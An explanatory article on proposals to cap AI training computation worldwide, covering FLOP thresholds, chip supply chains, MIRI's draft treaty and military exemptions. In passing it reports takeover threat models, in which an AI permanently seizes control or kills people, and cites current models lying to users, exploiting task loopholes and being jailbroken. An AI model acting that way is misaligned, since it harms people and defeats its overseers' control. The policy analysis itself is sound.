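# Enforcing a worldwide limit on AI training: feasibility, legitimacy and military exemptions

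## What a limit on AI training would restrict

A limit on AI training is a proposed rule that would forbid anyone to create or substantially modify an AI model using more than a set amount of computation. Its supporters want states to adopt the rule by treaty and enforce it worldwide through inspections, sanctions and, as a last resort, force. They mainly fear superintelligence, AI substantially better than humans at all cognitive tasks, which they expect developers to build before anyone knows how to control it. Such an international ban is usually called a halt. As of October 2026, no binding international limit on AI training is in force, and only proposals exist. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) wrote out a proposed agreement article by article for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit in California, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation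 of Artificial Superintelligence*. Even they say that the political will for it does not yet exist.

### Training and the machines that do it

A model like the one behind ChatGPT is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, that turn an input such as a question into an output such as an answer. A training run is the computation that sets these numbers. A computer feeds the model some data, compares the model's output with the output wanted, adjusts the parameters slightly to shrink the difference, and repeats this an enormous number of times. Developers usually train a model first on a huge body of text (pre-training) and then on narrower material or on its own scored attempts at tasks (post-training). Running the finished model is called inference. A halt on training would not restrict inference, so people could keep using the models they already have. But the same chips are used for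 both, which makes it harder for inspectors to check that a halt is being followed.

A limit on AI training would cap the total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, used to train a model. A recent frontier model takes about 10^26 FLOP. Ostrovsky calculates in *What you need to know about AI energy use* that if everyone on Earth did one operation every second, they would need about 400 million years to finish. This total is different from a machine's speed, which is measured in FLOP per second. A developer can reach the same total with many chips in a short time or with few chips in a long time, so a limit on the total needs a second limit on how much computing speed anyone may own without monitoring.

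AI training runs on specialised processors, whose computing power analysts commonly measure in equivalents of Nvidia's H100, a chip that performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second. Companies pack the chips into data centres, where cooling takes a good share of the electricity. The largest known data centre, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing power of about 1.5 million H100s, according to *Trends in AI*, a dashboard from the research institute Epoch AI. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI laboratories within Google and Meta together probably used under half of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, so a limit that bound only those companies would leave a great deal of capacity uncovered.

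### Why the proposals count operations

Nobody can foresee from a planned training run what the finished model will be able to do, so governments cannot ban only the dangerous runs. Scher and colleagues say they would prefer to limit capabilities directly but fall back on computation as "an available proxy". Testing a model after training does not solve the problem, because the model already exists by then. If merely running it can cause a catastrophe, governments have to control inference too, which is far more invasive.

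Training computation works as a proxy for a model's ability because of what researchers call scaling laws. As developers spend more computation on training, the model's prediction error falls along a fairly predictable curve, and lower error tends to go with greater ability. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) also describes several practical advantages. A developer can estimate the number of operations before training starts, and an outside party, such as the company renting out the chips, can check it without seeing trade secrets. A developer who cuts computation to stay under the threshold will generally end up with a weaker model, which reduces the benefit of evading the limit. And because computation costs money, a high threshold does not affect small developers.

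Training computation is only a rough measure of a model's ability, though. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), OpenAI probably trained GPT-5 on less computation than GPT-4.5 because it concentrated on post-training a smaller model. Developers also need fewer operations each year to achieve the same ability, so a fixed limit allows more capable models over time.

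GPT-5 is also relevant to a dispute over which computation to count. In 2024 Heim and Koessler recommended counting only pre-training, because fine-tuning, the later adjustment of a trained model, usually took about 1% as much computation, and about 14% in the largest ordinary case they knew of. An explanatory clause in the European Union's AI Act suggests counting everything done before release. Scher and colleagues count both stages as training and set a separate, lower ceiling of 10^23 FLOP for further training of models that predate the agreement. Counting only pre-training now looks hard to defend, at least for a ban, because a developer could take a permitted base model and do the forbidden amount of computation in the later stages.

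Researchers disagree more deeply about what such a rough measure should be used to decide. Heim and Koessler want to use it as a first filter. A developer that crosses the threshold would have to notify a regulator and test the model, and the test results would determine what precautions are required. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) goes further and rejects using compute thresholds to define when a risky activity may go ahead. Lawmakers have mostly used compute thresholds as a first filter. The EU presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses systemic risk, and requires its provider to evaluate it, report serious incidents and secure it against theft. A 2023 US executive order required developers to report training runs above 10^26 FLOP, until President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Neither rule prohibited training runs above a certain size.

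A halt on AI training would prohibit many harmless models. Scher and colleagues defend a halt because nobody knows at what point training becomes dangerous, and a limit set too high could be catastrophic. They would allow supervised exceptions in fields such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles. The strength of this defence depends almost entirely on how one rates the danger. People who think extinction is a real possibility will accept many needless prohibitions, but others will see a rule that mostly bans harmless models.

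### How many chips a forbidden run needs

Scher and colleagues put their strict threshold, above which they would forbid a run altogether, at 10^24 FLOP. Between 10^22, the monitored threshold, and 10^24 a developer would need approval and inspectors would watch the run. Below 10^22 nobody would have to ask. They also propose that nobody may keep a cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents outside a monitored facility. Simple division connects the chip limit to the training limits:

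time = total FLOP ÷ (number of chips × operations per second per chip × utilisation)

Developers can train with 8-bit numbers, which are less precise than 16-bit ones but which an H100 processes about twice as fast, at roughly 1,980 trillion operations per second. Chips spend part of their time waiting for data, so 50% utilisation is a realistic, if slightly optimistic, assumption. That leaves 990 trillion useful operations per second for each chip, or about 1.58 × 10^16 for sixteen of them. At that rate, sixteen chips would perform 10^22 operations in about 7.3 days and 10^24 in about two years.

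The owner of a cluster just under the limit of sixteen H100s could reach the monitored threshold in a week without anyone noticing, but would need two years of uninterrupted running to break the ban itself. Counting 8-bit operations at a discount would double what the owner could do within the rules, so the draft counts them in full. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. With 1,600 of them, which would cost about $50 million at the same price, the banned run would take a week. Many companies could afford that, let alone states, so the strict threshold also restricts training on clusters much smaller than the giant data centres that make the news.

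Published estimates of the compute used to train existing models give a rough idea of which ones a limit would cover. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4, released in 2023, took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, though it labels the figure low-precision. It estimates about 5 × 10^26 FLOP for Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that Scher and colleagues describe as near the state of the art in August 2025, took far less.

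| Training run or threshold | FLOP | Time on 16 H100s (8-bit, 50% utilisation) |
|---|---|---|
| Monitored threshold | 10^22 | 7.3 days |
| Strict threshold | 10^24 | 2 years |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3 × 10^24 | 6 years |
| GPT-4 | 2 × 10^25 | 40 years |
| Grok 4 | 5 × 10^26 | 1,000 years |

The Grok 4 figure rests largely on public statements by xAI that Epoch AI calls vague. It corresponds to 246 million hours on a single H100, or roughly 100,000 H100s running for a hundred days, at a cost of about $490 million. In September 2026, Grok 4's training run was still the largest with a published estimate in Epoch AI's records. No such estimate exists for the leading closed models of 2026, whose developers do not disclose the details. Larger runs have probably taken place, because the training computation of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020.

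If a single run could use the whole of Colossus 2 at 50% utilisation, it would pass 10^24 FLOP in about eleven minutes. *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* (Lee, 2025) makes a more careful calculation for the largest site at the time and arrives at more than 20 such runs a month. A data centre that lawfully serves existing models could therefore also break the limit in an afternoon, so inspectors have to monitor the sites they know about as well as search for unknown ones.

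### The supply chain

Enforcing a limit on the computation used in AI training depends on how few firms can make advanced AI chips. ASML, in the Netherlands, is the only maker of extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest circuit patterns onto silicon. TSMC, in Taiwan, uses them to make almost all of the world's most advanced processors, and it also dominates the packaging step that joins processor and memory into one unit. The high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need comes from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States. In *How to Catch a GPU*, a study of how inspectors might enforce AI agreements, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) conclude that this concentration makes it practical to track every new AI chip from the factory to a monitored building. If tracking failed, states could stop production by closing a handful of plants. They think no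 one today could build a secret factory for frontier chips, because such a plant is too large and complex to build unseen.

States also gain leverage because AI chips typically last only a few years, so whoever controls production soon controls most of the usable stock. Inspectors can tell an AI chip from a phone chip, for example, by its large memory and specialised circuits for multiplying matrices, so they could leave most of the electronics industry alone.

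Control of the chip supply chain does nothing about the roughly 20 million frontier AI chips already in the world, and China is building its own supply chain, as Scher and colleagues concede. Only the governments with a say over ASML, TSMC and the memory makers have this leverage, and one of the indispensable places is Taiwan, whose status China disputes. Koopmanschap and Barten call control of the supply chain sufficient, but they mean technically sufficient, because they deliberately leave legal, commercial and sovereignty frictions out of their analysis.

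### Rule, verification, enforcement and legitimacy

People who argue about whether a halt could "work" are often arguing about different things. The rule is what the parties (the states that have joined) promise to do, such as not to carry out any training run above 10^24 FLOP. Verification means finding out whether they keep the promise. Enforcement covers whatever anyone does to prevent, stop or punish a violation, from export controls to force. Legitimacy concerns who has the right to make the rule and impose it, including on people who never agreed to it.

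The rule, its verification and the response to violations can each fail even if the others work. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) points out that inspectors might establish beyond doubt that a model was trained with fewer operations than the limit allows, yet the model could still be dangerous. The rule would then have failed in its purpose despite successful verification. Good verification also doesn't guarantee a response to violations. If a government openly trains a forbidden model, inspectors have nothing to discover, but the other parties still have to decide what they are willing to do about it.

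Suppose the government in question never signed the agreement. It has broken no promise, and although other states may know exactly where its data centre is and have the means to destroy it, their right to do so remains unsettled. In practice, some devices can serve both verification and enforcement. A chip that reports its own activity is a verification tool, and if it also contains a remote off-switch, it is an enforcement tool too. Baker and colleagues suggest that several parties should have to approve any use of such a switch, a proposal that concerns legitimacy as much as engineering.

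The main positions on a worldwide limit on AI training differ over what kind of limit is achievable. Scher and colleagues, among others, want a halt that binds every developer, including governments, and that the parties would also enforce against outsiders. Others would limit companies but exempt governments, or at least their militaries, from some or all of the restrictions. A third group would rely on deterrence instead of a treaty, with rival states threatening to sabotage any project that comes close to superintelligence. Critics of all three positions argue that no halt can be enforced, or that enforcing one would do more harm than the AI it prevented.

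## The case for a halt that binds every developer

Supporters of a halt without exceptions believe that a superintelligence built with today's methods would probably kill everyone, including the people who built it. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who lead the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), put the claim in the title of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Scher and colleagues, who work at the same institute, turned the conclusion into a draft agreement in November 2025. Their argument for exempting nobody runs roughly as follows:

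1. A superintelligence built anywhere would endanger everyone on Earth.
2. Nobody yet knows how to make one safe.
3. It therefore makes no difference who builds it, and no company, government or army can be exempt.

Scher and colleagues agree that people could do great harm with AI as a tool, for example by designing a biological weapon or running a police state, but they think humanity would probably survive that. They worry more about AI systems that stop being tools and could permanently take control from humans. Such a system might kill people deliberately, to stop them from building a rival, or as a side effect of pursuing a goal unrelated to human survival. In either case, people on another continent would be in as much danger as those near the data centre.

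The claim that nobody can make superintelligence safe rests on how developers produce AI. They train a model rather than write its behaviour line by line. Training sets hundreds of billions or even trillions of numbers, and researchers cannot tell from them why a model made a particular choice, or edit them to give it a particular goal. As evidence that this matters, Scher and colleagues note that users can get round current models' restrictions with carefully worded requests, and that some models lie to users or exploit loopholes in their tasks despite their developers' efforts to stop them. Developers who can't solve these problems, the argument goes, are unlikely to solve much harder ones in time. Some AI companies hope that AI systems will do the safety research for them. Scher and colleagues reply that early systems may be too weak to solve the problem and stronger ones too dangerous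 to rely on.

They acknowledge that they do not fully defend this claim. Their evidence shows fairly well that developers lack reliable control over today's models, but it gives weaker support to the claim that a superintelligence would turn on people.

If both claims are right, it doesn't matter who builds a superintelligence. Nuclear weapons give a state an advantage over its rivals, but a state that builds a superintelligence it can't control gains nothing because it will be among the victims, as Scher (2025) pointed out in a talk, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* Restraint by a few careful countries would not help much. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If the United States and China both stopped but did nothing about anyone else, the next developer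 would probably need a couple of years to catch up.

The argument depends on the second claim. A government that thought its own scientists could control a superintelligence would care very much who built it first, and would want an exemption for itself. People who favour exempting governments generally assume that such control is possible.

Scher and colleagues also want the halt to come well before superintelligence, and in particular before anyone trains an AI that can do AI research by itself, because progress might then become too fast to control. Scher compares the present course to driving towards a cliff in fog, where it makes sense to brake now because the driver doesn't know how far away the edge is.

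MIRI's staff think catastrophe is the most likely outcome, but they argue that even a 10% chance of human extinction would be reason enough for a halt, because governments already take strict precautions, in the nuclear industry for example, against accidents that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill millions of times fewer people. They say estimates of around 10% are common among experts. They cite a 2023 survey in which 38% of respondents from leading AI conferences put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 10% or more, assuming that someone builds AI that outperforms humans at every task, though most respondents put it lower. A 10% risk would also justify a halt only if the halt left the world safer, after allowing for the chance that it fails and for any wars that enforcing it might start. Scher and colleagues believe that it would, but they don't estimate those risks.

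### From a magazine article to draft treaties

The idea reached a wide audience in March 2023, when Yudkowsky wrote an article for *TIME*. More than a thousand people had just signed an open letter asking AI laboratories to pause their largest training runs for six months. Yudkowsky refused to sign because he thought the letter asked for far too little. He called for an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on large training runs with no exceptions for governments or militaries, and wrote that states should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike.

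Later that year Andrea Miotti, then at the AI company Conjecture, proposed a similar ban as a treaty. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) called for a moratorium on AI systems above 10^24 FLOP and regulation of those above 10^21. The ban covers "civilian or military" development, as well as possession and use, so, taken literally, it would have outlawed GPT-4, which was well over the limit and already on sale. To enforce the treaty, states would only promise to take appropriate measures, report suspected violations to the United Nations Security Council and negotiate later about an international agency.

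MIRI's researchers have written two much more detailed drafts. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published on the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book, would set up a new agency under a council of fifteen states. The council would include the five permanent members of the Security Council and ten elected states, and a simple majority could order an inspection. The November 2025 draft by Scher and colleagues replaces this with an Executive Council whose only initial members are the United States and China, each with a veto. They argue that these two countries hold the real power over AI, and that a small council can change the rules quickly. Other states could join and propose amendments, but the Council could reject them, and its own amendments would bind everyone.

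### What the 2025 draft would require

Under the November 2025 draft, each state would promise not to carry out training runs above 10^24 FLOP or let anyone else within its jurisdiction do so. Further training of older models would have a lower limit of 10^23 FLOP, because by mid-2025 developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP and released many of them for anyone to download. Governments can't recall those models, but they can try to stop people from making them much more capable.

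A developer planning a run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would first have to show all the training code and data to the Coalition Technical Body, a new organisation that would coordinate inspections. Inspectors from both the United States and China would then have to approve the run in writing at the site. The developer could use only training methods from an approved list. These rules would affect more than the big AI companies. MIRI's *Summary*, a plain-language guide published in 2026, compares 16 H100s to the cluster of a well-funded university lab, and a cluster of that size passes 10^22 FLOP in about a week.

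States would have 120 days after the agreement takes effect to find every cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents on their territory, bring it into a declared facility and register it. Owners would keep their chips, and a large data centre could stay where it is as long as inspectors could monitor it. Owners of smaller clusters might have to move them into a bigger facility and use them remotely, as cloud computing customers already do.

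The deadline doesn't fit the timetable estimated in the paper's appendix. Under that timetable, states would register clusters of more than 10,000 H100-equivalents on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10 and those above 100 by day 100. The smallest could take two years. If the estimate is right, many states acting in good faith would be in breach of the agreement four months after it took effect.

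Inspectors would also track every new AI chip from the factory to a declared facility, and any factory they could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. Member states would normally refuse to sell these chips to non-members. The Executive Council could cap annual production to prevent any country from stockpiling chips, leaving the agreement and racing to build superintelligence before others could react.

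To check that nobody was training a forbidden model, inspectors could install cameras in the declared facilities, measure electricity use and rerun samples of the work the owner had declared. If they could not tell what a set of chips was doing, the owner would have to switch the chips off.

The draft also restricts research, because better training methods would let developers build dangerous models with fewer operations. The restrictions cover new ways of training more capable general-purpose models, methods that spread a training run over many small sites, and the design and manufacture of better AI chips. The Coalition Technical Body would decide which of this work to watch and which to ban, and states could not fund, teach or publish banned work. American and Chinese officials could interview researchers and place auditors inside some organisations. Work on applications such as medical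 diagnosis or drug discovery would remain unrestricted as long as it did not make AI more capable in general.

A state that suspected a hidden data centre could request a challenge inspection. If the Executive Council agreed, the suspected state would have to let inspectors in within 24 hours. No state would have to accept more than 20 such inspections a year unless the Council changed the limit.

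When the Council found a violation, it could order closer monitoring, make the state give up AI hardware or call for sanctions. States could also restrict trade, freeze assets, refuse visas and appeal to the Security Council. If all this failed, or in an emergency, they could take what the draft calls "protective actions", which range from cyber sabotage and seizing chips to military strikes on data centres. A state would first need credible evidence that someone was working towards superintelligence or about to start. It would have to publish its reasons and its conditions for stopping, and it could not use the action to take territory or overthrow a government. Whether international law would permit any of this is a separate question.

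An inspection needs the prior agreement of both Council members, but a single state may take protective action, including an attack, on its own judgement, and the Council reviews it afterwards. Since the Council decides by consensus, the United States or China could probably also block any finding against itself. Scher and colleagues accept the risk of abuse because they think an explicit threat will deter violations and expect states to defend themselves whatever a treaty permits.

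A state would gain little freedom by leaving the agreement. It would have to give a year's notice, then hand over or disable all its covered clusters and its advanced chip-making equipment. Afterwards it would still face protective actions if it worked towards superintelligence.

### Military and classified computing

Scher and colleagues do not exempt military or classified computing from their draft, but they don't name it in the main prohibitions either. Readers have to put several provisions together to see what a defence ministry would be allowed to do.

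The definitions in Article II depend on what a machine does and how powerful it is, not on who owns it. A training run is "any computational process" that optimises an AI's parameters in the ways the article describes. States must declare any set of AI chips above the limit, and the examples include "every supercomputer". Article IV forbids large training runs by the state itself and by anyone within its jurisdiction, so a run by an army would break the agreement just as a company's would.

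Article IV allows exceptions that might cover military projects. Besides medical and self-driving projects, the Coalition Technical Body may authorise larger runs for safety evaluations and for other activities that its Director-General considers safe. The article doesn't name military projects, but the last category doesn't exclude them, so in principle the Director-General could approve one if neither the United States nor China objected. In their notes on the article, the authors also expect some training data to be classified, and call for limits on inspectors' access so that it doesn't leak.

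Article VII, on checking how chips are used, comes closest to a concession. It allows different methods for different facilities, depending partly on how sensitive they are for national security. At a sensitive site, inspectors might rely more on automated monitoring and have less physical access. In their notes, Scher and colleagues explain that armed forces and intelligence agencies may not want any monitoring of their data centres, many of which have nothing to do with AI, but they insist that someone must verify that these sites aren't doing dangerous AI work. The rule about switching off chips that inspectors cannot check has no military exception. Scher and colleagues concede that other states may see lighter checks for some facilities as unfair, which could weaken support for the agreement.

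Article X makes no separate provision for challenge inspections at military sites, so a state would formally have to open a military base within 24 hours, like any other suspected site. But the United States and China could each veto an inspection of their own bases, a power no other state would have. Under the earlier draft, a majority of the fifteen-member council could have outvoted either country. Scher and colleagues think foreign intelligence services may miss what happens inside military facilities, and hope that whistleblowers will report it.

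Under Article XII, states could take protective action against any state or other actor, whether or not it had joined the agreement, and military data centres are not exempt. States would also promise not to retaliate against a measured protective action. Read literally, the article would commit a nuclear power in advance not to strike back if another state bombed a military data centre on its soil, as long as the attack met the article's conditions. It is hard to imagine any nuclear power keeping that promise.

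The draft therefore applies the same training limits to armies and companies but would let inspectors check armies less closely. Adding Miotti's phrase "civilian or military" to Article IV would be useful because governments would then have no basis for claiming an implied exemption.

### Where to draw the line

Miotti and the MIRI team both set the ban's threshold at 10^24 FLOP. According to secondhand accounts, other proposals for strict limits set it much higher, at 10^25 FLOP in a 2025 proposal by Al Ramiah and colleagues, and at 10^27 FLOP in both Anthony Aguirre's 2025 essay *Keep the Future Human* and a later plan by Miotti and several co-authors.

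| Proposal | Ban begins at (FLOP) | Lighter oversight begins at (FLOP) | Ban compared with GPT-4's training run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miotti, 2023 | 10^24 | 10^21 | One twentieth |
| Scher and colleagues, 2025 | 10^24 | 10^22 | One twentieth |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues, 2025 | 10^25 (secondhand) | Not compared | Half |
| Aguirre, 2025 | 10^27 (secondhand) | Not compared | 50 times |
| Miotti and co-authors | 10^27 (secondhand) | Not compared | 50 times |

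People who want much the same thing have proposed limits that differ by a factor of a thousand, and these limits would amount to different policies. A ban starting at 10^27 FLOP, about twice the size of Grok 4's training run, would let developers go on making models like today's and outlaw only the next generation. A ban starting at 10^24 FLOP would stop them from training new models even on the scale of GPT-4, which dates from 2023.

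Scher and colleagues chose such a low limit partly because nobody knows how much training is dangerous, and partly to leave a margin for better training methods. They cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by about two-thirds each year. At that rate, in a little over six years a run of 10^24 FLOP could produce a model as capable as one trained with 10^27 FLOP today. A high limit would soon be useless unless states kept lowering it or stopped research into better training methods. Miotti's 2023 treaty relies on lowering the limit, which would be reviewed at least once a year. Scher and colleagues would ban the research and also let the Director-General lower the limit immediately in an emergency, for up to thirty days without the Council's approval.

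Even if two proposals set the same number, their limits may differ. Scher and colleagues count each 8-bit operation as a full operation, whereas Miotti counts 32-bit operations and does not explain how to convert the lower-precision operations that developers mostly use for training.

The limit on unmonitored chips has also changed. In his August 2025 talk, Scher put it at eight H100-equivalents, half the figure in the November draft. The annotations to the book's treaty describe eight as clearly safe and sixteen as likely to be safe for some time. They also call many of the treaty's numbers best guesses, and its drafters say they are neither policymakers nor well versed in international law. The exact numbers should therefore carry little weight, but the choice between freezing AI at its present level and pushing it back several years would matter a great deal to anyone asked to sign.

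### What its supporters concede

Scher and colleagues list the drawbacks of their proposed agreement. The world would lose the benefits of more capable AI, the United States would give up its technological lead, and companies and financial markets would suffer losses. Inspections might leak sensitive information. Scher regards finding small data centres and checking compliance with the research ban as weak points of the plan, and fears that both will become harder the longer governments wait.

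The halt might last for decades. Before states lifted it, Scher and colleagues would want years of proven success in making AI safe and agreement among experts that the methods work. They also foresee that leaders might have to choose between keeping the halt, even though a secret project could be breaking it, and abandoning it to build superintelligence themselves.

They also admit that governments could abuse an agreement that concentrates AI chips in a few places, monitors training and tracks researchers. They answer that the present course is worse, because an aligned superintelligence, one that did what its owners wanted, might give between one and ten people unrivalled power over everyone else. But that tyranny could arise only if someone first solved the safety problem, which they consider unlikely on the present course, whereas the surveillance powers in their draft would exist from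 the start. They suggest safeguards, such as keeping those powers narrow and requiring several countries to agree to their use. Still, the risk of extinction is a much stronger argument for their case than the risk of tyranny.

The most immediate obstacle is that governments don't want such an agreement. Scher and colleagues wrote in 2025 that neither the United States nor China was worried enough to stop. When they published the work in conference proceedings in July 2026, they still acknowledged in the abstract that the political will did not exist. MIRI replies that political will often appears suddenly, for instance after a crisis or a near miss. In the meantime, the institute suggests smaller steps. The United States and China might first promise not to use AI for cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, then tell each other about major training runs in advance, and only then negotiate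 binding limits.

Calls for a halt have reached national politics in 2026. Miotti made the case again in the magazine *Persuasion*. Zee News (2026) reported that in September, after the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI had agreed that AI development should slow down, the US senator Bernie Sanders replied that a driver racing towards a cliff should hit the brakes. Sanders (2026) called on President Trump to negotiate a treaty with President Xi of China that would pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence. Trump showed no sign of agreeing, and Common Dreams' *Sanders Urges 'Great Deal Maker' Trump to Forge 'Comprehensive' AI Treaty* quotes him as saying that "whoever wins AI, wins."

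Sanders also has a bill that would ban superintelligence permanently and create a Cabinet-level department to police the AI industry, as Barrett (2026) reported on 23 September in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*. The permanent ban goes further than the halt Scher and colleagues want, which would last only until someone can build superintelligence safely. But a national law could not stop developers outside American jurisdiction, such as those in China, so a halt without exceptions would still need the treaty.

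## The case for exempting governments and militaries

Governments that have adopted binding rules on AI have often exempted their own armed forces and intelligence agencies. A worldwide limit on training could do the same, binding companies but not defence ministries. Governments want these exemptions so that they can keep up with their rivals. A different proposal, whose supporters hope to end that rivalry, would exempt only one international laboratory, which would study the most powerful AI on behalf of all the member states.

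### What existing AI law leaves out

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, is the best-known example. Article 2(3) exempts AI systems sold or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", "regardless of the type of entity" doing the work, so the exemption covers private contractors as well as armies. The word "exclusively" limits the exemption, so a company that sells the same system to soldiers and hospitals must still follow the Act when it sells to hospitals.

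The European Commission's first draft of the AI Act, in 2021, exempted only purely military systems. In December 2022, national governments agreed on a position that widened the exemption to defence and national security, and the final law kept the wider exemption. Civil-rights groups such as the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law objected that a government could use banned surveillance tools simply by saying they were for national security.

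According to the Act's preamble, the EU's treaties make national security the sole responsibility of each member state, and international law is a better place for rules on military AI. But international law contains few rules written for military AI. The Belfer Center's *Code, Command, and Conflict*, a report by a Harvard study group, finds no global agreement on the subject, only several overlapping sets of non-binding principles.

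The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation separate from the EU, opened its own AI treaty, the Framework Convention, for signature in September 2024. Article 3 states that "Matters relating to national defence do not fall within the scope of this Convention." The negotiators had little choice about this, because the organisation's founding statute already excluded defence from its work. They chose to exempt national security as well, so no state has to apply the convention to activities that protect its national security interests, although those activities must still comply with international law, including human rights law. During the negotiations, civil-society groups campaigned against the national security exemption and against the leeway that the treaty gives states over private companies.

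Both laws show what governments insist on, but they are weak precedents for a limit on training. They deal mainly with unsafe products and violations of rights, and when a state misuses a surveillance system, most of the victims live in that state. People who want a halt worry about an accident that would kill people everywhere. A limit that copied the EU's wording would also let a company do an otherwise forbidden training run if the model was only for an army. The rules would apply if somebody later found a civilian use for the model, but by then it would already exist.

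### Why governments want to be exempt

Defence is a core power of the state, and few governments want foreigners to decide what their armed forces may build. But states have accepted limits on their own weapons in arms-control treaties, so this argument is not enough on its own to justify an exemption.

A more practical worry is that inspectors who check what a military data centre is computing might learn about intelligence sources, weapon designs or war plans. This need for secrecy is a reason to exempt armies from some inspections, but not from the training limit itself. A government could accept a limit of 10^24 FLOP for its own forces and still keep foreign inspectors out of its bases, although other states would then largely have to trust that it was complying.

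Military need is a better argument for lifting the limit. If a state outside the agreement, or a member that cheated, trained a model unusually good at finding weaknesses in software or planning operations, states that had kept to the limit would have to defend themselves with older models. Armies already benefit from much less advanced systems. According to the Belfer Center, Ukraine used software from the American company Palantir during the liberation of Kherson to combine commercial satellite images with classified intelligence, which allowed it to strike Russian positions precisely from long range. TechSpot's *The Pentagon just signed AI deals with OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, and Nvidia* reports that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research and engineering, wants AI to give American forces "absolute decision superiority".

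However, armed forces could keep using much of their current AI during a halt, because they could still run existing models and train small ones. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) lists 26 military systems that use AI, most of them drones, aircraft, vehicles or vessels. A model that recognises tanks or steers a drone probably takes far fewer operations to train than the proposed limits allow.

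The argument from military need is therefore mainly about future general-purpose models. Its weakness here is that exempting every army also lets a state's rivals train more powerful models. An exemption helps a state only if it expects to stay ahead of its rivals, and not every state can expect that.

Des Browne (2026), a former British defence secretary, argues in a commentary for the Royal United Services Institute, a London defence think tank, that a model nobody can control would not defend anyone. He says no state has an interest in anyone building a technology that could take away every state's sovereignty, so all governments should in principle be able to agree on a ban. Transformer's *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research* concedes that the major military powers have a clear incentive to seek superintelligence, but warns that they could lose control of their own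 military systems.

This answer will persuade only a defence ministry that believes superintelligence would be uncontrollable. It also doesn't cover models well short of superintelligence, many of which a limit of 10^24 FLOP would forbid. Some of these would be useful to an army and probably no harder to control than the models it already uses. The case for a military exemption is strongest for these models, and it weakens as the limit rises.

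Finally, states may refuse to sign without an exemption. Simmons-Edler and colleagues note that policymakers may resist regulating military AI unilaterally for fear of losing a strategic advantage. A treaty should cause less fear because it would bind rivals too, provided that each side could check the other's compliance. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic is less encouraging. Anthropic wanted its contract to rule out using its models for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous lethal weapons. Vincent (2026) reports in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that the Pentagon insisted on having the models for "all lawful purposes" and declared the company a supply chain risk when the talks broke down. The two sides are now in court. Officials who would not accept two restrictions from an American supplier are unlikely to welcome much broader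 ones from an international body, even if China accepted them too.

A halt without exceptions achieves nothing if no major power signs it, so a limit that exempts governments and militaries could still be worthwhile. It would stop companies from racing to train larger models for the public. It would probably also leave fewer projects, which governments could guard more closely. The gain in safety would depend on how many companies kept training models under military contracts.

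### What armed forces use today

The US military uses frontier models from private companies for operations as well as office work. TechSpot reports that the military used Anthropic's Claude models during the conflict with Iran and in a 2026 operation against the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro. In May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies, including OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX, to bring advanced AI onto its classified networks. *Pentagon Signs Agreements With 8 Companies for Classified AI Deployment* (Edwards, 2026) reports that the Pentagon wants these systems to combine data and help commanders make decisions.

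The Pentagon opened GenAI.mil, a platform for everyday work, in December 2025. By mid-2026 its 1.7 million users had made more than 100,000 custom AI agents, according to a speech by the Pentagon's chief AI officer (Edwards, 2026, *Cameron Stanley*). By the end of August the Pentagon had added ChatGPT and Grok, which it is making available to 3 million military and civilian workers (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access*).

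These numbers show how many people can use the models, but they are weaker evidence of how much the armed forces depend on them. One official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home achieved as much as four hours on government systems, where the official could not build agents or connect the AI to an inbox. The dispute with Anthropic is better evidence of dependence. Michael said that the Pentagon had made a mistake by relying on a single model. By 10 September it had moved about 90% of its classified work to other companies' models, and it expected to finish by the end of the month. The Pentagon could evidently replace one frontier model with another within months, but it did not try to do without one. Michael said he worried that a supplier might fall behind the frontier and leave American forces with a worse model. A halt would remove some of that worry, because the frontier would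 stop moving for everyone who observed the halt.

The Pentagon mostly buys its general-purpose models instead of training them. Edwards describes its purchasing policy as "commercial-first", and TechRadar's *Pentagon rolls out ChatGPT and Grok built for 'warfighter needs'* reports that the new models on GenAI.mil are special versions called ChatGPT Mil and Grok for Government. The armed forces also develop narrower systems with contractors, such as Project Maven, which began in 2017 with neural networks that recognised targets in surveillance data.

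Much less is public about China's military. The Belfer Center describes a policy of "military-civil fusion", which ties civilian AI companies to the armed forces, and laws that oblige companies to cooperate with the security services when asked. It cites researchers at Xi'an Technological University who used a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek to generate military simulations. Simmons-Edler and colleagues list ChatBIT, a command and planning system that the People's Liberation Army had demonstrated by 2024 but, as far as was publicly known, had not deployed. These examples suggest that China's armed forces also build on civilian developers' models, but don't show how heavily the forces rely on them in 2026.

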